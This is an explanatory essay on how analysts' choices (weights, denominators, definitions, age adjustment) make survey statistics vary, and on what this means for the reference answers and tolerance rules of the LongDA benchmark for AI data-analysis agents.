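# Many-analyst studies and the reference answers of survey-analysis benchmarks

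## What a survey question leaves the analyst to decide

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts answer the same question with the same data, and the organisers compare their results. The results often differ. When 29 teams used the same football records to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players, their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds to nearly three times the odds.

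A survey-analysis benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of questions about survey data, each with one stored figure, the reference answer. A program compares the AI system's answer with the reference answer and rejects it if the two differ by too much. This method takes little effort, is repeatable, and is fair for many questions. But if competent people can get different numbers from the same survey file, some of the rejected answers may be as good as the reference. How often that happens depends on how much the question and the survey's documentation leave the analyst to decide.

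### From a question to a number

Analysts usually answer a simple question like "What share of American adults has obesity?" with data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Staff of the National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), interview a sample of people at home and then examine them in mobile clinics. The center publishes reports on the results and releases the microdata, the file of individual responses and measurements, so that other people can recompute the figures.

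In *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults*, Emmerich, Fryar and colleagues (2024) estimated that 40.3% of adults had obesity from August 2021 to August 2023. The estimate depended on five choices. For the variable, they used body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. They rounded BMI to one decimal place and then counted 30 or more as obesity, so someone at 29.96 counts. Their population was everyone aged 20 or over except pregnant women and people in the armed forces or institutions. They handled missing answers by leaving out adults without a measured height or weight, and they used the survey weight that the center makes for the examination.

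The last choice was whether to summarize the data as a plain percentage or one adjusted to a standard age structure, so that an ageing population does not distort comparisons over time. For obesity, both come to 40.3%. For severe obesity, a BMI of 40 or more, the plain figure is 9.4% and the age-adjusted one is 9.7%. Emmerich and colleagues lead with 9.4%. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026), written for the same center about the same examinations, leads with 9.7%.

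### Survey weights

A survey weight is the number of people in the population that a respondent represents. In the simplest case it is 1 divided by the probability of selection, so a person with a 1 in 5,000 chance of entering the sample represents 5,000 people. CDC's *Weighting*, a tutorial for NHANES users, explains how the agency calculates the weights in the file. Its statisticians multiply the chances of selection at each stage (the area, the segment within it, the household, the person) and take the reciprocal. They then adjust for people who did not take part, and finally scale the weights so that the totals by sex, age, and race and Hispanic origin match the Census Bureau's.

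Weighting matters because NHANES has in many years recruited some groups in larger numbers than their share of the population, to get reliable figures for them. In 2015–2016, non-Hispanic Black people made up 21.4% of the people interviewed but only 11.9% after weighting. CDC reports that 32.1% of adults had high blood pressure by the weighted estimate, compared with 35.9% unweighted. The gap was much wider among Hispanic adults (23.1% weighted, 33.4% unweighted), partly because people aged 60 and over were overrepresented in the Hispanic sample.

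CDC also gives a rule for choosing between weights. The NHANES files include several because fewer people attend the examination than the interview (9,544 compared with 9,971 in 2015–2016), and fewer still give fasting blood. Under the rule, analysts find the variable collected from the smallest group and use the weight made for that group.

### Five invented respondents

A small example shows how much these choices can change a figure. Five people answer a question with yes, yes, no, don't know and no. Their weights are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 5, so they represent ten people. The weighted share saying yes is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is a respondent's weight and yᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for anything else. The denominator includes everyone the analyst decides to count.

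| Weights | "Don't know" | Calculation | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Left out | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| Ignored | Counted | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Used | Left out | 2 ÷ 9 | 22.2% |
| Used | Counted | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

Weighting makes the most difference here. The fifth respondent, who said no, represents half the population, but an unweighted count treats that person like any other. If the question is about the population and the documentation requires weights, as CDC's does, the unweighted answer of 50% is wrong. It would be correct for a question about the people interviewed.

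If neither the question's wording nor the documentation makes clear whether the don't-know belongs in the denominator, an analyst can justify either 20%, which includes it, or 22.2%, which leaves it out.

Pollsters regularly have to decide how to treat people who say they don't know how they will vote. YouGov, a British polling company, publishes two sets of figures for its voting polls. Its headline numbers come from a model that assigns undecided people to parties, on the assumption that they will vote like others with the same demographics and past politics. Its detailed tables keep the don't-knows in. More in Common (2023), a research organisation that also polls in Britain, had until then left undecided people out, which it described as a common method. That method assumes that they will either stay at home or split as everyone else does. The assumption looked doubtful in 2023, because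 people who had voted Conservative in 2019 were over five times as likely as Labour voters to say they did not know. When More in Common asked the undecided a second question pressing them to choose, over half named a party, and Labour's lead fell from 19.4 points to 17.2. The drop may not be due only to the change in method, because the second question also gave the pollster new information.

Other ways of handling missing answers are plainly wrong. According to CDC's *General Information about NHANES Documentation Files*, NHANES questionnaire files store a refusal as a run of 7s and a don't-know as a run of 9s. An analyst who averages a variable without removing these codes gets a meaningless result. The error is not always visible in the result. Suppose the invented file stores yes as 1, no as 2 and don't know as 9, and a script mistakenly treats every value other than 1 as a no. The weighted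 estimate is then 20%, the same as if the analyst had deliberately kept the don't-know in the denominator.

### The estimand

The 20% and the 22.2% do not contradict each other, because the first is the share of the whole population that says yes and the second is the share among people who give a yes or a no. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate, including its measure, population and definition, the *estimand*. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that researchers should state this quantity precisely and independently of any statistical model. In their framework, the researcher first sets a theoretical estimand, the quantity the argument is about. The researcher then links it to an empirical estimand, a quantity that observable data can reveal and that bears on the theoretical one under stated assumptions. The researcher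 chooses how to estimate the empirical estimand only after these two steps.

Until the estimand is fixed, a difference between two answers cannot show that either analyst is wrong, because each may be right about a different quantity. Suppose the estimand is the share of the whole population that would say yes if everyone had to choose. The estimate is then 22.2% if undecided people would split like the rest, 20% if they would all say no, and 30% if they would all say yes. Analysts could then use evidence about undecided people to determine which estimate is closest.

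### Why an answer and its reference disagree

Suppose a benchmark stores 22.2% as the answer to the five-respondent question, and an analyst reports a different figure. One possible cause is **analyst error**, meaning a mistake in calculation or code, or a choice that the question, the documentation or statistical theory rules out. Reporting the 50% figure is an analyst error if the documentation requires weights.

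**Analyst discretion** refers to the choices that the question and documentation leave open. For example, if neither specifies the denominator of a percentage, an analyst might choose one and report 20%. This is a defensible answer, meaning that the analyst made no mistakes in reaching it and a competent analyst could justify the choices behind it.

The benchmark can also be at fault. In a **reference fault**, someone may have stored 32.2 by mistake, or the marking program may compare a proportion, 0.222, with a percentage. A missing instruction is harder to spot. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from US national surveys, takes one of its questions from the obesity report by Emmerich and colleagues. The question specifies adults aged 20 and older and gives the BMI threshold, but it omits the report's exclusion of pregnant women, so an analyst who includes them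 is still following the question as written.

A missing instruction and a matter of discretion look alike to the analyst, but they differ in how the reference answer was produced. If its writers followed a rule that is missing from the benchmark, adding the rule repairs the question. If there was never an accepted rule, an added instruction picks one of several good answers, which makes marking easier but does not show that the other answers were mistakes.

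### When a reference answer is unique

The condition for fair marking can be put exactly. Let *D* be the set of defensible answers to a query, given its wording and the documents supplied with it. Let *r* be the reference answer and *t* the tolerance, the distance from *r* within which the program still accepts an answer. The reference is unique only if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ *t* for every answer *a* in *D*.

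Every defensible answer must fall within the tolerance around the reference. If one falls outside, the program can reject an answer from an analyst who made no mistake.

Li and colleagues set the tolerance at 5% of the reference or 1 unit, whichever is larger. With 22.2% as the reference, their rule accepts answers from about 21.1% to 23.3%, so 20% fails. With 20% as the reference, it accepts 19% to 21%, so 22.2% fails. Using the midpoint as the reference would fail both answers, because the tolerance would be about 1.06 points and each answer would be 1.11 points away. Only changing the question or the marking rule would fix this. For instance, telling analysts to leave out the don't-know response would reduce *D* to the single answer 22.2%.

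For severe obesity, the reference is 9.4% and the rule accepts any answer within one percentage point, from 8.4% to 10.4%, so an analyst who reports the age-adjusted figure of 9.7% is also marked correct. A question can therefore leave choices open and still have a single reference answer, provided the choices hardly change the result. However, a tolerance wide enough to accept the defensible answers also accepts some wrong ones. One percentage point is more than a tenth of 9.4%, so an answer with a small coding mistake could easily pass.

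The condition's main weakness is *D*, because no formula lists the defensible answers, so someone has to judge which choices a competent analyst could justify. Many-analyst studies provide some evidence by recording what trained people do with the same file. However, many analysts can make the same mistake, and a choice can be sound even if only one of them makes it.

### Descriptive queries and hypothesis tests

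Much of the best-known many-analyst evidence comes from tests of hypotheses, such as that immigration reduces support for welfare. To test a hypothesis like this with survey data, analysts need to choose a statistical model, which other influences to hold constant, and what result would count as support. A descriptive query, such as the share of adults with obesity, requires no causal theory. Wide disagreement between teams testing a hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that they would disagree as widely about a percentage.

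Descriptive figures can still vary a good deal, most clearly in election polls. In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters’ decisions*, Clinton (2024), who co-directs a university poll, weighted one national survey from October 2024 in several ways he considers reasonable. Among the 1,718 respondents whose answers he used, Kamala Harris led Donald Trump by 6.0 points before any weighting. Matching the sample to the 2020 electorate by sex, age, race, education and region raised the lead to 9.0 points. Also matching it on party identification cut the lead to 3.9 points using the Pew Research Center's figures and to 0.9 using Gallup's, a range too wide for a tolerance of about a point to cover.

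Independent pollsters have produced the same kind of spread. Gelman (2016), a statistician, took part in an exercise in which four pollsters received the same raw data from a Florida poll and reported four different results. His group weighted by party registration instead of the party that respondents named. The sample came from voter lists, so the group knew each person's registration, and it weighted the sample to match the distribution in the previous election.

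Elections eventually supply a true figure to check estimates against. After a large polling miss in a Wisconsin primary, Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, used voter records to reweight one pollster's interviews to match the people who vote in summer primaries. The raw data missed the final margin by about 24 points, and the reweighted data missed it by about 10. Morris already knew the result, so the improvement is less impressive than it would have been in a forecast, but it suggests that some defensible weights are much better than others.

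These ranges do not apply directly to federal surveys. A pollster has to guess who will vote and base the weights on that guess. For NHANES, the population already exists, the Census Bureau estimates its size and make-up, and the weights come with the data file. Analysts who use those weights correctly can still differ in which variable they choose, whom they exclude, how they handle missing answers and how they summarize the results. In the obesity figures, at least, the choice of summary changed the result by 0.3 points or less.

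## LongDA: 505 questions from United States national surveys

The obesity question with the missing exclusion comes from LongDA, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026 to test whether AI agents can compute official statistics from raw survey files. An agent is a language model that searches documents and runs code in steps before it submits an answer. Each reference answer in LongDA is a figure from a government publication, so anyone can compare the wording of a query with the method used to produce the figure.

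### From government reports to queries

Li and colleagues started with 17 national surveys from six federal agencies. For each survey, they collected the data files, the documentation and the agency's own analytical publications, of which there were 30 across all the surveys. NHANES supplies 99 of the 505 queries, taken from nine short reports. The annual supplement to the Current Population Survey supplies another 76, from three reports on income, poverty and health insurance. Some of the other surveys cover state tax collections, public pension funds or university research spending rather than people.

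The questions and answers come from the publications, which the agent never sees. It gets the data files and the documentation, which averages 263,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and reaches a maximum of more than 735,000. The ten earlier benchmarks that Li and colleagues list for comparison have contexts of at most about 5,200 tokens per query.

Each query consists of a question, an answer structure, and additional information. One question is "What were the obesity prevalences for men and women?" The answer structure is either a single number (221 queries) or a fixed-length list with a label for each position (284 queries). The additional information gives a definition or a unit, and is empty for many queries.

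The agent receives all the queries from one publication together. It is instructed to rely on the documentation instead of prior knowledge and to apply sampling weights when the survey design requires them. It has up to 100 steps to search and read documents, take notes and run Python code, and must then submit a number or a list of numbers. It cannot ask what a question means or submit a second figure under a different definition. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for analyses that develop over many exchanges, classes LongDA as mainly single-turn, meaning the whole task arrives at once.

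### Are the queries unambiguous?

According to Li and colleagues, the three parts are the minimum needed to make a query "unambiguous for automatic evaluation". They do largely make the form of the answer unambiguous. For example, one query on state finances asks what percentage of total revenue came from intergovernmental revenue and insurance trust revenue. The wording could mean one combined share or two separate ones, but the answer structure has two labelled positions, so the expected answer is two separate shares.

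The claim is weaker for the estimand. In the obesity block, the additional information repeats the BMI formula, rounding and thresholds almost word for word from the "Definitions" section of the report by Emmerich and colleagues. Li and colleagues did not copy the exclusion of pregnant women, which appears a few paragraphs later under "Data source and methods". They also did not specify whether the overall figures should be age-adjusted. They say they added definitions and clarifications where a publication specifically noted them. This approach can easily miss a rule that an agency treats as part of its method, and one missing rule affects all nine obesity queries because they concern the same adults.

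One could test the claim directly by giving the queries and documentation to survey analysts who had not seen the publications and counting how often they arrived at the same estimand. Li and colleagues describe no such test, so nobody knows how many of the 505 queries have a gap like the one in the obesity block.

Li and colleagues write that they first verified for each publication that the public data can produce the reference answers, and add that the publication typically includes an explicit statement of this. Their check sounds more like looking for that statement than repeating a calculation, and they report no recomputed figures. The obesity report contains no such statement.

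The distinction matters because agencies hold data they do not release. According to the NHANES demographics codebook, confidentiality rules keep some demographic variables out of the public files, and pregnancy status is given only for women aged 20 to 44. If an agency computed a published figure from a fuller internal file, a competent analyst with the public file might not be able to reproduce it. The mismatch would then be a fault in the reference answer, even if the query described the estimand perfectly.

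### What the marking rule accepts

LongDA's tolerance is 5% of the reference answer, with a minimum of 1, so it is always 1 when the reference answer is below 20, whatever the unit.

| Reference | Accepted answers | Largest accepted error, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% to 42% | 5% |
| 20% | 19% to 21% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% to 5% | 25% |
| $3,000 billion | $2,850 billion to $3,150 billion | 5% |
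| $3 trillion | $2 trillion to $4 trillion | 33% |

Li and colleagues added the minimum of 1 to avoid penalizing small references too heavily. This is understandable for percentages. Without it, the rule would accept only answers from 3.8% to 4.2% for a reference of 4%, and a minor difference in how two analysts handled missing values could make one of them fail. But with the minimum, the rule accepts quite large mistakes in small percentages.

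The rule works badly for amounts of money in large units. One LongDA query asks for total state government revenue in 2021, in trillions of dollars. The last two rows of the table show the effect with an invented total of $3 trillion. If the marking program applies the rule as printed, an answer in trillions can be off by $1 trillion and still pass, while an answer in billions can be off by only $150 billion. The tolerance is almost seven times as wide in trillions, although the choice of unit has no bearing on whether an analysis is right.

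Emmerich and colleagues report a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the 40.3% obesity figure, close to LongDA's tolerance of 2.0, but sampling error is a poor basis for the tolerance. The standard error describes how far a sample estimate is likely to fall from the population value. Two analysts with the same file have the same sample, so sampling error can't explain a difference between their answers.

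Li and colleagues checked whether the choice of 5% mattered by re-marking the answers of four models with tolerances from 1% to 20%. More answers passed as the tolerance grew, but the ranking of the models and the gaps between them stayed about the same. If the minimum tolerance of 1 stayed in place, even the 1% setting was not very strict for answers that are percentages, because every reference up to 100 still had a tolerance of one point. A stable ranking is also weak evidence about whether the rejected answers were wrong, because the order of the models would not change if a missing instruction made them all fail the same queries.

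How LongDA marks lists is less clear. Li and colleagues write that they apply the tolerance to each element, and they define the match rate as the proportion of queries that meet the condition. Under that definition, every match rate should correspond to a whole number of queries out of 505. GPT-5's rate of 69.16% does not, because 349 queries would give 69.11% and 350 would give 69.31%. Of the eleven models in the main results, only GPT-5 High has a match rate that fits a whole number (348 queries), whereas the figures for valid answers fit whole numbers for all eleven.

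The most likely explanation is partial credit, so that a list with three of four elements correct earns three quarters of a point. A total of 349.25 points would give 69.16%. With partial credit, the reported match rates would be somewhat higher than the share of queries that a model answered completely correctly.

### GPT-5 and the obesity block

Li and colleagues print a log of OpenAI's GPT-5 working through the nine obesity queries. GPT-5 first reread the task, then searched the codebooks for BMXBMI, the file's name for the BMI variable. It had not yet opened a codebook, so it must have learned the name in training. Li and colleagues think such prior knowledge is one reason for the model's high score. GPT-5 then confirmed in the codebook that BMXBMI was the right variable and that the file gives BMI to one decimal place, the same rounding as in the published report.

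Finding the survey weight took longer. GPT-5 searched the overview of the examination files for "weight" and found nothing. It then found two weights in the demographics codebook, one for the interview and one for the examination, with a note that the choice depends on the analysis. The file covers 11,933 people, of whom 8,860 had the examination. GPT-5 chose the examination weight because BMI comes from the examination, as CDC's rule about the smallest group requires. These weights range from about 4,600 to 227,000, so some respondents count almost fifty times as much as others.

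GPT-5 combined three education codes into the category "high school or less" and left out people who had refused to answer or did not know. Emmerich and colleagues seem to have done much the same, because their three education groups add up to 5,926 of the 5,929 adults in the analysis. Whether to leave these people out is up to the analyst, but the choice affected only three people.

The log shows that GPT-5 searched the demographics codebook for "preg", with a comment in its code about possible exclusions, and found the variable for pregnancy status. In its next step, it searched the body-measures codebook for any mention of excluding pregnant women. But the same code also loaded the data, calculated all the answers and submitted them, so the search result could not affect the calculation. The search showed that the file includes measurements of pregnant women, but GPT-5 finished the task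 without changing anything.

This was a careless way to check, but the answers are still defensible. The query asks about adults aged 20 and over, and the codebook passages that GPT-5 found mention pregnant women without telling analysts to remove them. The effect on the results was small:

| Group | Emmerich and colleagues | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, ages 20–39 | 35.5% | 35.6% |
| Obesity, high school or less | 44.6% | 44.5% |
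| Obesity, some college | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Severe obesity, ages 20–39 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Severe obesity, ages 40–59 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Severe obesity, women aged 40–59 | 14.7% | 14.6% |

All of GPT-5's figures for men, and its figure for women aged 60 and over, match the published ones to the decimal. Differences appear only in groups that include younger women, as one would expect if including pregnant women caused them. Running the same code with pregnant women excluded would show whether it did.

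No difference exceeds 0.2 points, so the answers pass easily, and Li and colleagues count the whole block as correct. The log for this block is better evidence of reproducibility than a sentence in a publication would be, because it shows that the public files give almost exactly the published results. It also suggests that GPT-5 did not simply recall the answers from training, since a model that had memorized the report would have given 35.5% for the youngest group.

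The missing exclusion goes undetected here because of the tolerance, and errors can also go undetected. Li and colleagues point out that using the interview weight for BMI would bias the estimates, and given the documentation, that choice is an analyst error. It would be detected in LongDA's overall obesity figure only if the bias exceeded two percentage points.

### Scores

The log comes from one of the best performers. GPT-5 had the highest match rate, 69.16%, and GPT-5 High, which uses more reasoning effort, scored 68.91%. The best model outside the GPT-5 family was DeepSeek-V3.2, at 53.00%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, but they are still useful for seeing what we can learn from a match rate about the answers behind it.

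Li and colleagues also report coverage, the share of queries for which a model submitted an answer in the required form. Dividing the match rate by coverage shows roughly how often a model was right when it gave a usable answer.

| Model | Coverage | Match rate | Match rate ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.09% | 69.16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 High | 94.65% | 68.91% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.33% | 53.00% | 79% |
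| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 61.58% | 47.82% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.50% | 40.81% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.53% | 12.15% | 26% |

By this measure DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better than GPT-5, but it may not have been the better analyst, because it may have completed mainly the easier queries. The last column does show that DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed in the overall ranking largely because it gave no usable answer to a third of the queries. The problem for GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from OpenAI, was instead that most of its usable answers were wrong by LongDA's standard.

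Averaged over all models, coverage was 82.5% for single numbers and 42.5% for lists, and the match rates were 50.9% and 28.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score on lists to harder calculations as well as to the stricter format. But the match rate among usable answers, calculated by dividing the match rate by coverage, was about 68% for lists and 62% for single numbers, though partial credit may have raised the figure for lists. Most of the extra difficulty therefore seems to be in producing a complete list in the right form.

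### The answers that failed

GPT-5 lost about 156 of the 505 available points. For 45 queries it gave no answer in the required form, and those failures have little to do with analyst discretion. It lost the other 111 or so points, 22% of the benchmark, on answers in the right form with numbers outside the tolerance. Some of these answers must contain mistakes. Others may follow a reasonable definition that differs from the publication's, or may be right where the stored figure is wrong or impossible to reproduce. The match rate counts all of these as zero, so discretion and reference faults could explain the loss of at most 22% of the points, and the true share could be far lower.

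Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding information in long documents. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they took away GPT-5's keyword search. The match rate fell from 69.16% to 58.30%, and coverage, the share of queries with a usable answer, fell by about the same amount, from 91.09% to 80.20%. The accuracy of the usable answers fell only from about 76% to 73%, so losing search mainly led GPT-5 to give fewer usable answers. The experiment shows that search matters, but not that poor search caused the wrong numbers that remained when GPT-5 had all its tools.

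The LongDA paper also infers from the similar scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 High that logical reasoning is not the bottleneck. This may be right, but missing rules could also explain at least part of the result. If a reference answer depends on a rule that is in neither the query nor the documentation, an agent cannot find the rule by thinking longer, so a benchmark with many such queries would also show little benefit from extra effort.

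The results for individual surveys suggest that choices already made in preparing the data file matter. Scores tended to be a little lower where the documentation was longer, but the National Survey on Drug Use and Health had comparatively high scores despite some 700,000 tokens of documentation. Li and colleagues think this is because its public file contains many variables that the agency has already derived from several raw answers. Such variables leave an analyst with less to calculate and fewer chances to make a mistake. They also leave fewer decisions on which two competent analysts could differ, so either effect, or both, could explain the high scores.

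Li and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys cover only a small part of real data analysis, that each survey comes from one fixed year, and that no query asks for a standard error or confidence interval. They also note that LongDA marks only final numbers, not the quality of the analysis that produced them. They do not mention ambiguous queries or wrong references as possible limitations. Counting these would require checking each rejected answer and comparing the agent's code with the publication's method.

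### Benchmarks with tighter tasks

Mathematica, a US policy research organisation, ran a smaller evaluation with more control over the questions. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes 35 validated questions, some descriptive and some causal, on public microdata from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. Models attempted the questions under two conditions, one where they could run code on the data and one where they had neither data nor code.

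The second condition produced large errors, as expected, and served mainly to check for leaked answers. If a model gives the right figure without any data, it has probably seen that figure in training. Li and colleagues report no comparable check for LongDA. They kept the publications away from the agents during the test, but the obesity report has been public since September 2024 and could be in a model's training data. The small discrepancies in GPT-5's log suggest that it didn't simply recall the published figures, but only for that one block.

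*Trusting your LLM*, a companion article by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), reports that models with code were right on 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks and that their scores varied more on the causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right but not every population estimate, so estimating a weighted percentage is not always easier for a model than a causal task. These scores are higher than LongDA's, but the tasks, models and prompts differed, so the gap does not measure how much of LongDA's failure rate comes from unclear queries.

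Mathematica's findings on documentation are more relevant. Dotter and Shao found clear metadata, structured prompts and controlled workflows critical to reliable results. Nigenda and colleagues add that badly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered performance across models. So some failures depend on the materials as well as on the model. When a label is unclear, a failure may be an error, if the model misread the variable, or a matter of discretion, if the model had to choose between two variables that both fit the question.

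A benchmark can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking simpler questions. Nguyen, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Questionnaire meets LLM*, test models on tasks such as looking up one respondent's answer or counting the respondents who have either diabetes or obesity. None of their six types of task involves survey weights. They also discard records with many missing values, so that gaps in the data don't explain a model's mistakes. On a simple count, an answer that differs from the reference is almost certainly wrong. Even on these tasks, accuracy varied by up to 8.8% with the format of the data and the prompt. But such a benchmark cannot test whether a model handles weights and missing answers sensibly, which is a large part of what survey analysts do.

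## Official statistics that change with the definition

Survey analysts also have to decide what everyday words such as "poor" and "uninsured" mean. Federal agencies publish several correct figures for each, and the gaps between them show how much a descriptive answer can vary without anyone making a mistake.

### High blood pressure

The share of American adults with high blood pressure, or hypertension, depends on the threshold used to define it. Doctors record two numbers, the pressure while the heart beats (systolic) and the pressure between beats (diastolic). Until 2017, American guidelines generally set the threshold at 140/90. That year, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered it to 130/80. Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2018), in *Potential US Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline*, applied both thresholds to the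 same NHANES participants from 2011–2014 and found hypertension in 45.6% of adults with the lower threshold and 31.9% with the higher one.

That 13.7-point gap is about six times what a 5% tolerance around 45.6% allows. Stating the threshold in the question removes the gap. In its recent figures, CDC counts people as having hypertension if their systolic pressure is at least 130, their diastolic pressure is at least 80, or they currently take medication to lower blood pressure. An analyst who used only the readings would miss people whose medication keeps their pressure below those thresholds.

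Even with this definition, there are two official figures for August 2021 to August 2023. The National Center for Health Statistics leads with 47.7% in its hypertension report, one of the nine NHANES reports behind LongDA. CDC, in a short notice based on the same survey, leads with 44.5%. The first figure is a crude rate, the plain weighted share of adults. The second is age-adjusted, which means that statisticians calculated a rate for each age group and then averaged the groups in fixed proportions:

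age-adjusted rate = Σ *sₐpₐ*

Here *pₐ* is the rate in age group *a*, and *sₐ* is that group's share of a standard population, in this case the US population of 2000. The rates by age in the center's report illustrate the calculation.

| Age | Adults with hypertension | Share of standard population |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 23.4% | 42.0% |
| 40–59 | 52.5% | 35.7% |
| 60 and over | 71.6% | 22.3% |

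Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives 44.5%. The crude rate is higher because today's adults are older than those of 2000, and hypertension becomes much more common with age.

With 47.7% as the reference, a 5% tolerance accepts answers from 45.3% to 50.1%, so the age-adjusted figure of 44.5% fails. Including "crude" or "age-adjusted" in the question would make clear which rate is wanted. Without either word, the crude rate is the better answer to "how many adults have it", because the adjusted rate is meant for comparisons and is not the share of any group of people now alive. An analyst who reports the adjusted rate without a label has therefore made a weak choice, though CDC's own headline figure could easily lead them to it.

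### Poverty

The Census Bureau publishes two U.S. poverty rates each year, both based on the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey (CPS). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the official rate for 2025 was 10.2%, and the rate under the Supplemental Poverty Measure was 13.1%.

For the official poverty measure, the Census Bureau compares a family's cash income before tax with a threshold. The thresholds date from the 1960s, when a government researcher multiplied the cost of a minimum food budget by three, and the bureau raises them each year with inflation. In 2025 the threshold was about $32,970 for a family of four, regardless of local prices.

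The supplemental measure defines income and need more broadly. The bureau adds tax credits and benefits such as food assistance to a family's income, and subtracts taxes, medical costs and the costs of work and child care. It compares the result with a threshold based on recent household spending and local housing costs. The supplemental measure also treats unmarried partners who live together as one unit, whereas the official measure treats them separately.

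A retired person who lives alone on $18,000 a year is above the official poverty line of about $16,330. But the supplemental measure subtracts medical spending. If the person spends $4,000 on medical care, that leaves $14,000 before any other adjustments, which may well be below the supplemental line. Cases like this help explain why the gap between the two measures is widest among older people.

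| Age | Official rate, 2025 | Supplemental rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| Under 18 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 18–64 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 65 and over | 9.8% | 15.4% |

For all ages, the two rates differ by 2.9 points. A 5% tolerance around 10.2% allows a difference of about half a point, and LongDA's minimum tolerance allows one point, so the supplemental rate would be marked wrong under both rules. For children, the two rates are the same, so a correct answer would not show which measure the analyst had used.

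The two measures can give the same poverty rate while classifying different people as poor. The Congressional Research Service counts 6.9 million people of all ages who are poor only by the official measure and 16.7 million who are poor only by the supplemental one. These groups partly cancel out in the overall rates, so the 2.9-point gap understates how differently the measures classify people.

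The supplemental rate is sometimes lower than the official one. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States* for 2024, the share of people with less than half the income they need is 4.2% by the supplemental measure and 5.0% by the official measure when both cover the same population. Under LongDA's rule, either figure would count as a match for the other, although they differ by more than 15%.

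If a question asks for the "official" poverty rate, it is clear which rate it means. The official measure has a legal basis in the Office of Management and Budget's Statistical Policy Directive 14, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Statement on Supplemental Poverty Measure* (2026). Even without the word "official", most analysts would take "the poverty rate" to mean the official one. There is less reason to use the official measure for a question such as "How many Americans can't afford basic needs?", because it doesn't count food assistance and tax credits that help people pay for those needs.

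The supplemental measure is also flawed, because people tend to underreport benefits in surveys. The Congressional Research Service found that the estimates include $42.1 billion in food assistance for 2025, compared with $95.8 billion in administrative records. This underreporting probably makes the supplemental rate too high. A benchmark can reasonably store the official rate as its answer to a question about "the poverty rate", but that does not make the official rate the more accurate description of hardship.

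### Health insurance

The question "How many Americans have no health insurance?" doesn't specify a period or a survey. The period matters because some people are uninsured for a few weeks between jobs and others for years. The table shows national figures for 2024, except where marked, from *Comparing Federal Government Surveys That Count the Uninsured* (2026) by SHADAC, a research center that studies data on health coverage.

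| Survey | Uninsured all year | Uninsured at one point in time |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| American Community Survey | – | 8.2% |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (2023) | 6.3% | – |

In the NHIS, the choice of period changes the figure by 3 percentage points. If the reference is 8.2%, an answer of 5.2% fails under both a 5% relative tolerance and LongDA's minimum tolerance of one percentage point. In the CPS, the same choice changes the figure by only half a point. That difference still fails under a plain 5% tolerance around 8.0%, where the upper limit is 8.4%, but passes under LongDA's rule.

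Even when the question specifies "for the whole year", the CPS and the NHIS differ by 2.8 points. The most likely reason is memory, because CPS interviewers ask between February and April about the whole previous calendar year, and people may have to think back as far as 16 months. Some may forget a short period of coverage and appear to have been uninsured all year, which would also explain why the two CPS figures are so close. SHADAC points out that NHIS respondents have a shorter period to remember.

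The wording of the questionnaire also matters. In 2000, the Census Bureau added a question to the CPS asking people who had reported no health coverage whether they had been uninsured for all of 1999. The estimated number of uninsured people fell from 42.6 million to 39.3 million, about 8%. An analyst can't undo an effect like this by choosing a better procedure, because it is already in the data.

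A question therefore has to name both the survey and the period. LongDA fixes the survey by supplying the files of only one at a time, and that survey's documentation can fix the period. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau's fact sheet on the CPS supplement, *Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance Coverage*, counts people as uninsured only if they had no coverage at any point in the year.

The long-term uninsured rate depends on how an analyst treats people whose time without insurance is unknown. In CDC's *Demographic Variation in Health Insurance Coverage 2024*, based on the NHIS, 5.1% of people had been uninsured for a year or more, 2.4% for less than a year, and 0.6% for an unknown length of time. The long-term figure would be 5.7% if everyone in the unknown group had been uninsured for at least a year, and about 5.5% if that group divided in the same way as the others. An analyst could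 defend any of these three figures, but a 5% relative tolerance around 5.1% would reject both 5.5% and 5.7%.

Organisations that analyse the NHIS get slightly different results. SHADAC estimates from the public files that 17.0 million people, or 5.2%, were uninsured for the whole year. CDC estimates that 17.1 million, or 5.1%, were uninsured for a year or more. The percentages differ by only 0.1 points, but SHADAC's is higher even though its count is lower, so the two must have used different denominators.

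### Obesity with the threshold stated

The answer is much more stable for the share of adults aged 20 and over with a BMI of 30 or more. The rate is 40.3% with or without age adjustment, because obesity is most common in middle age. Emmerich and colleagues report rates of 35.5% at ages 20–39, 46.4% at 40–59 and 38.9% at 60 and over.

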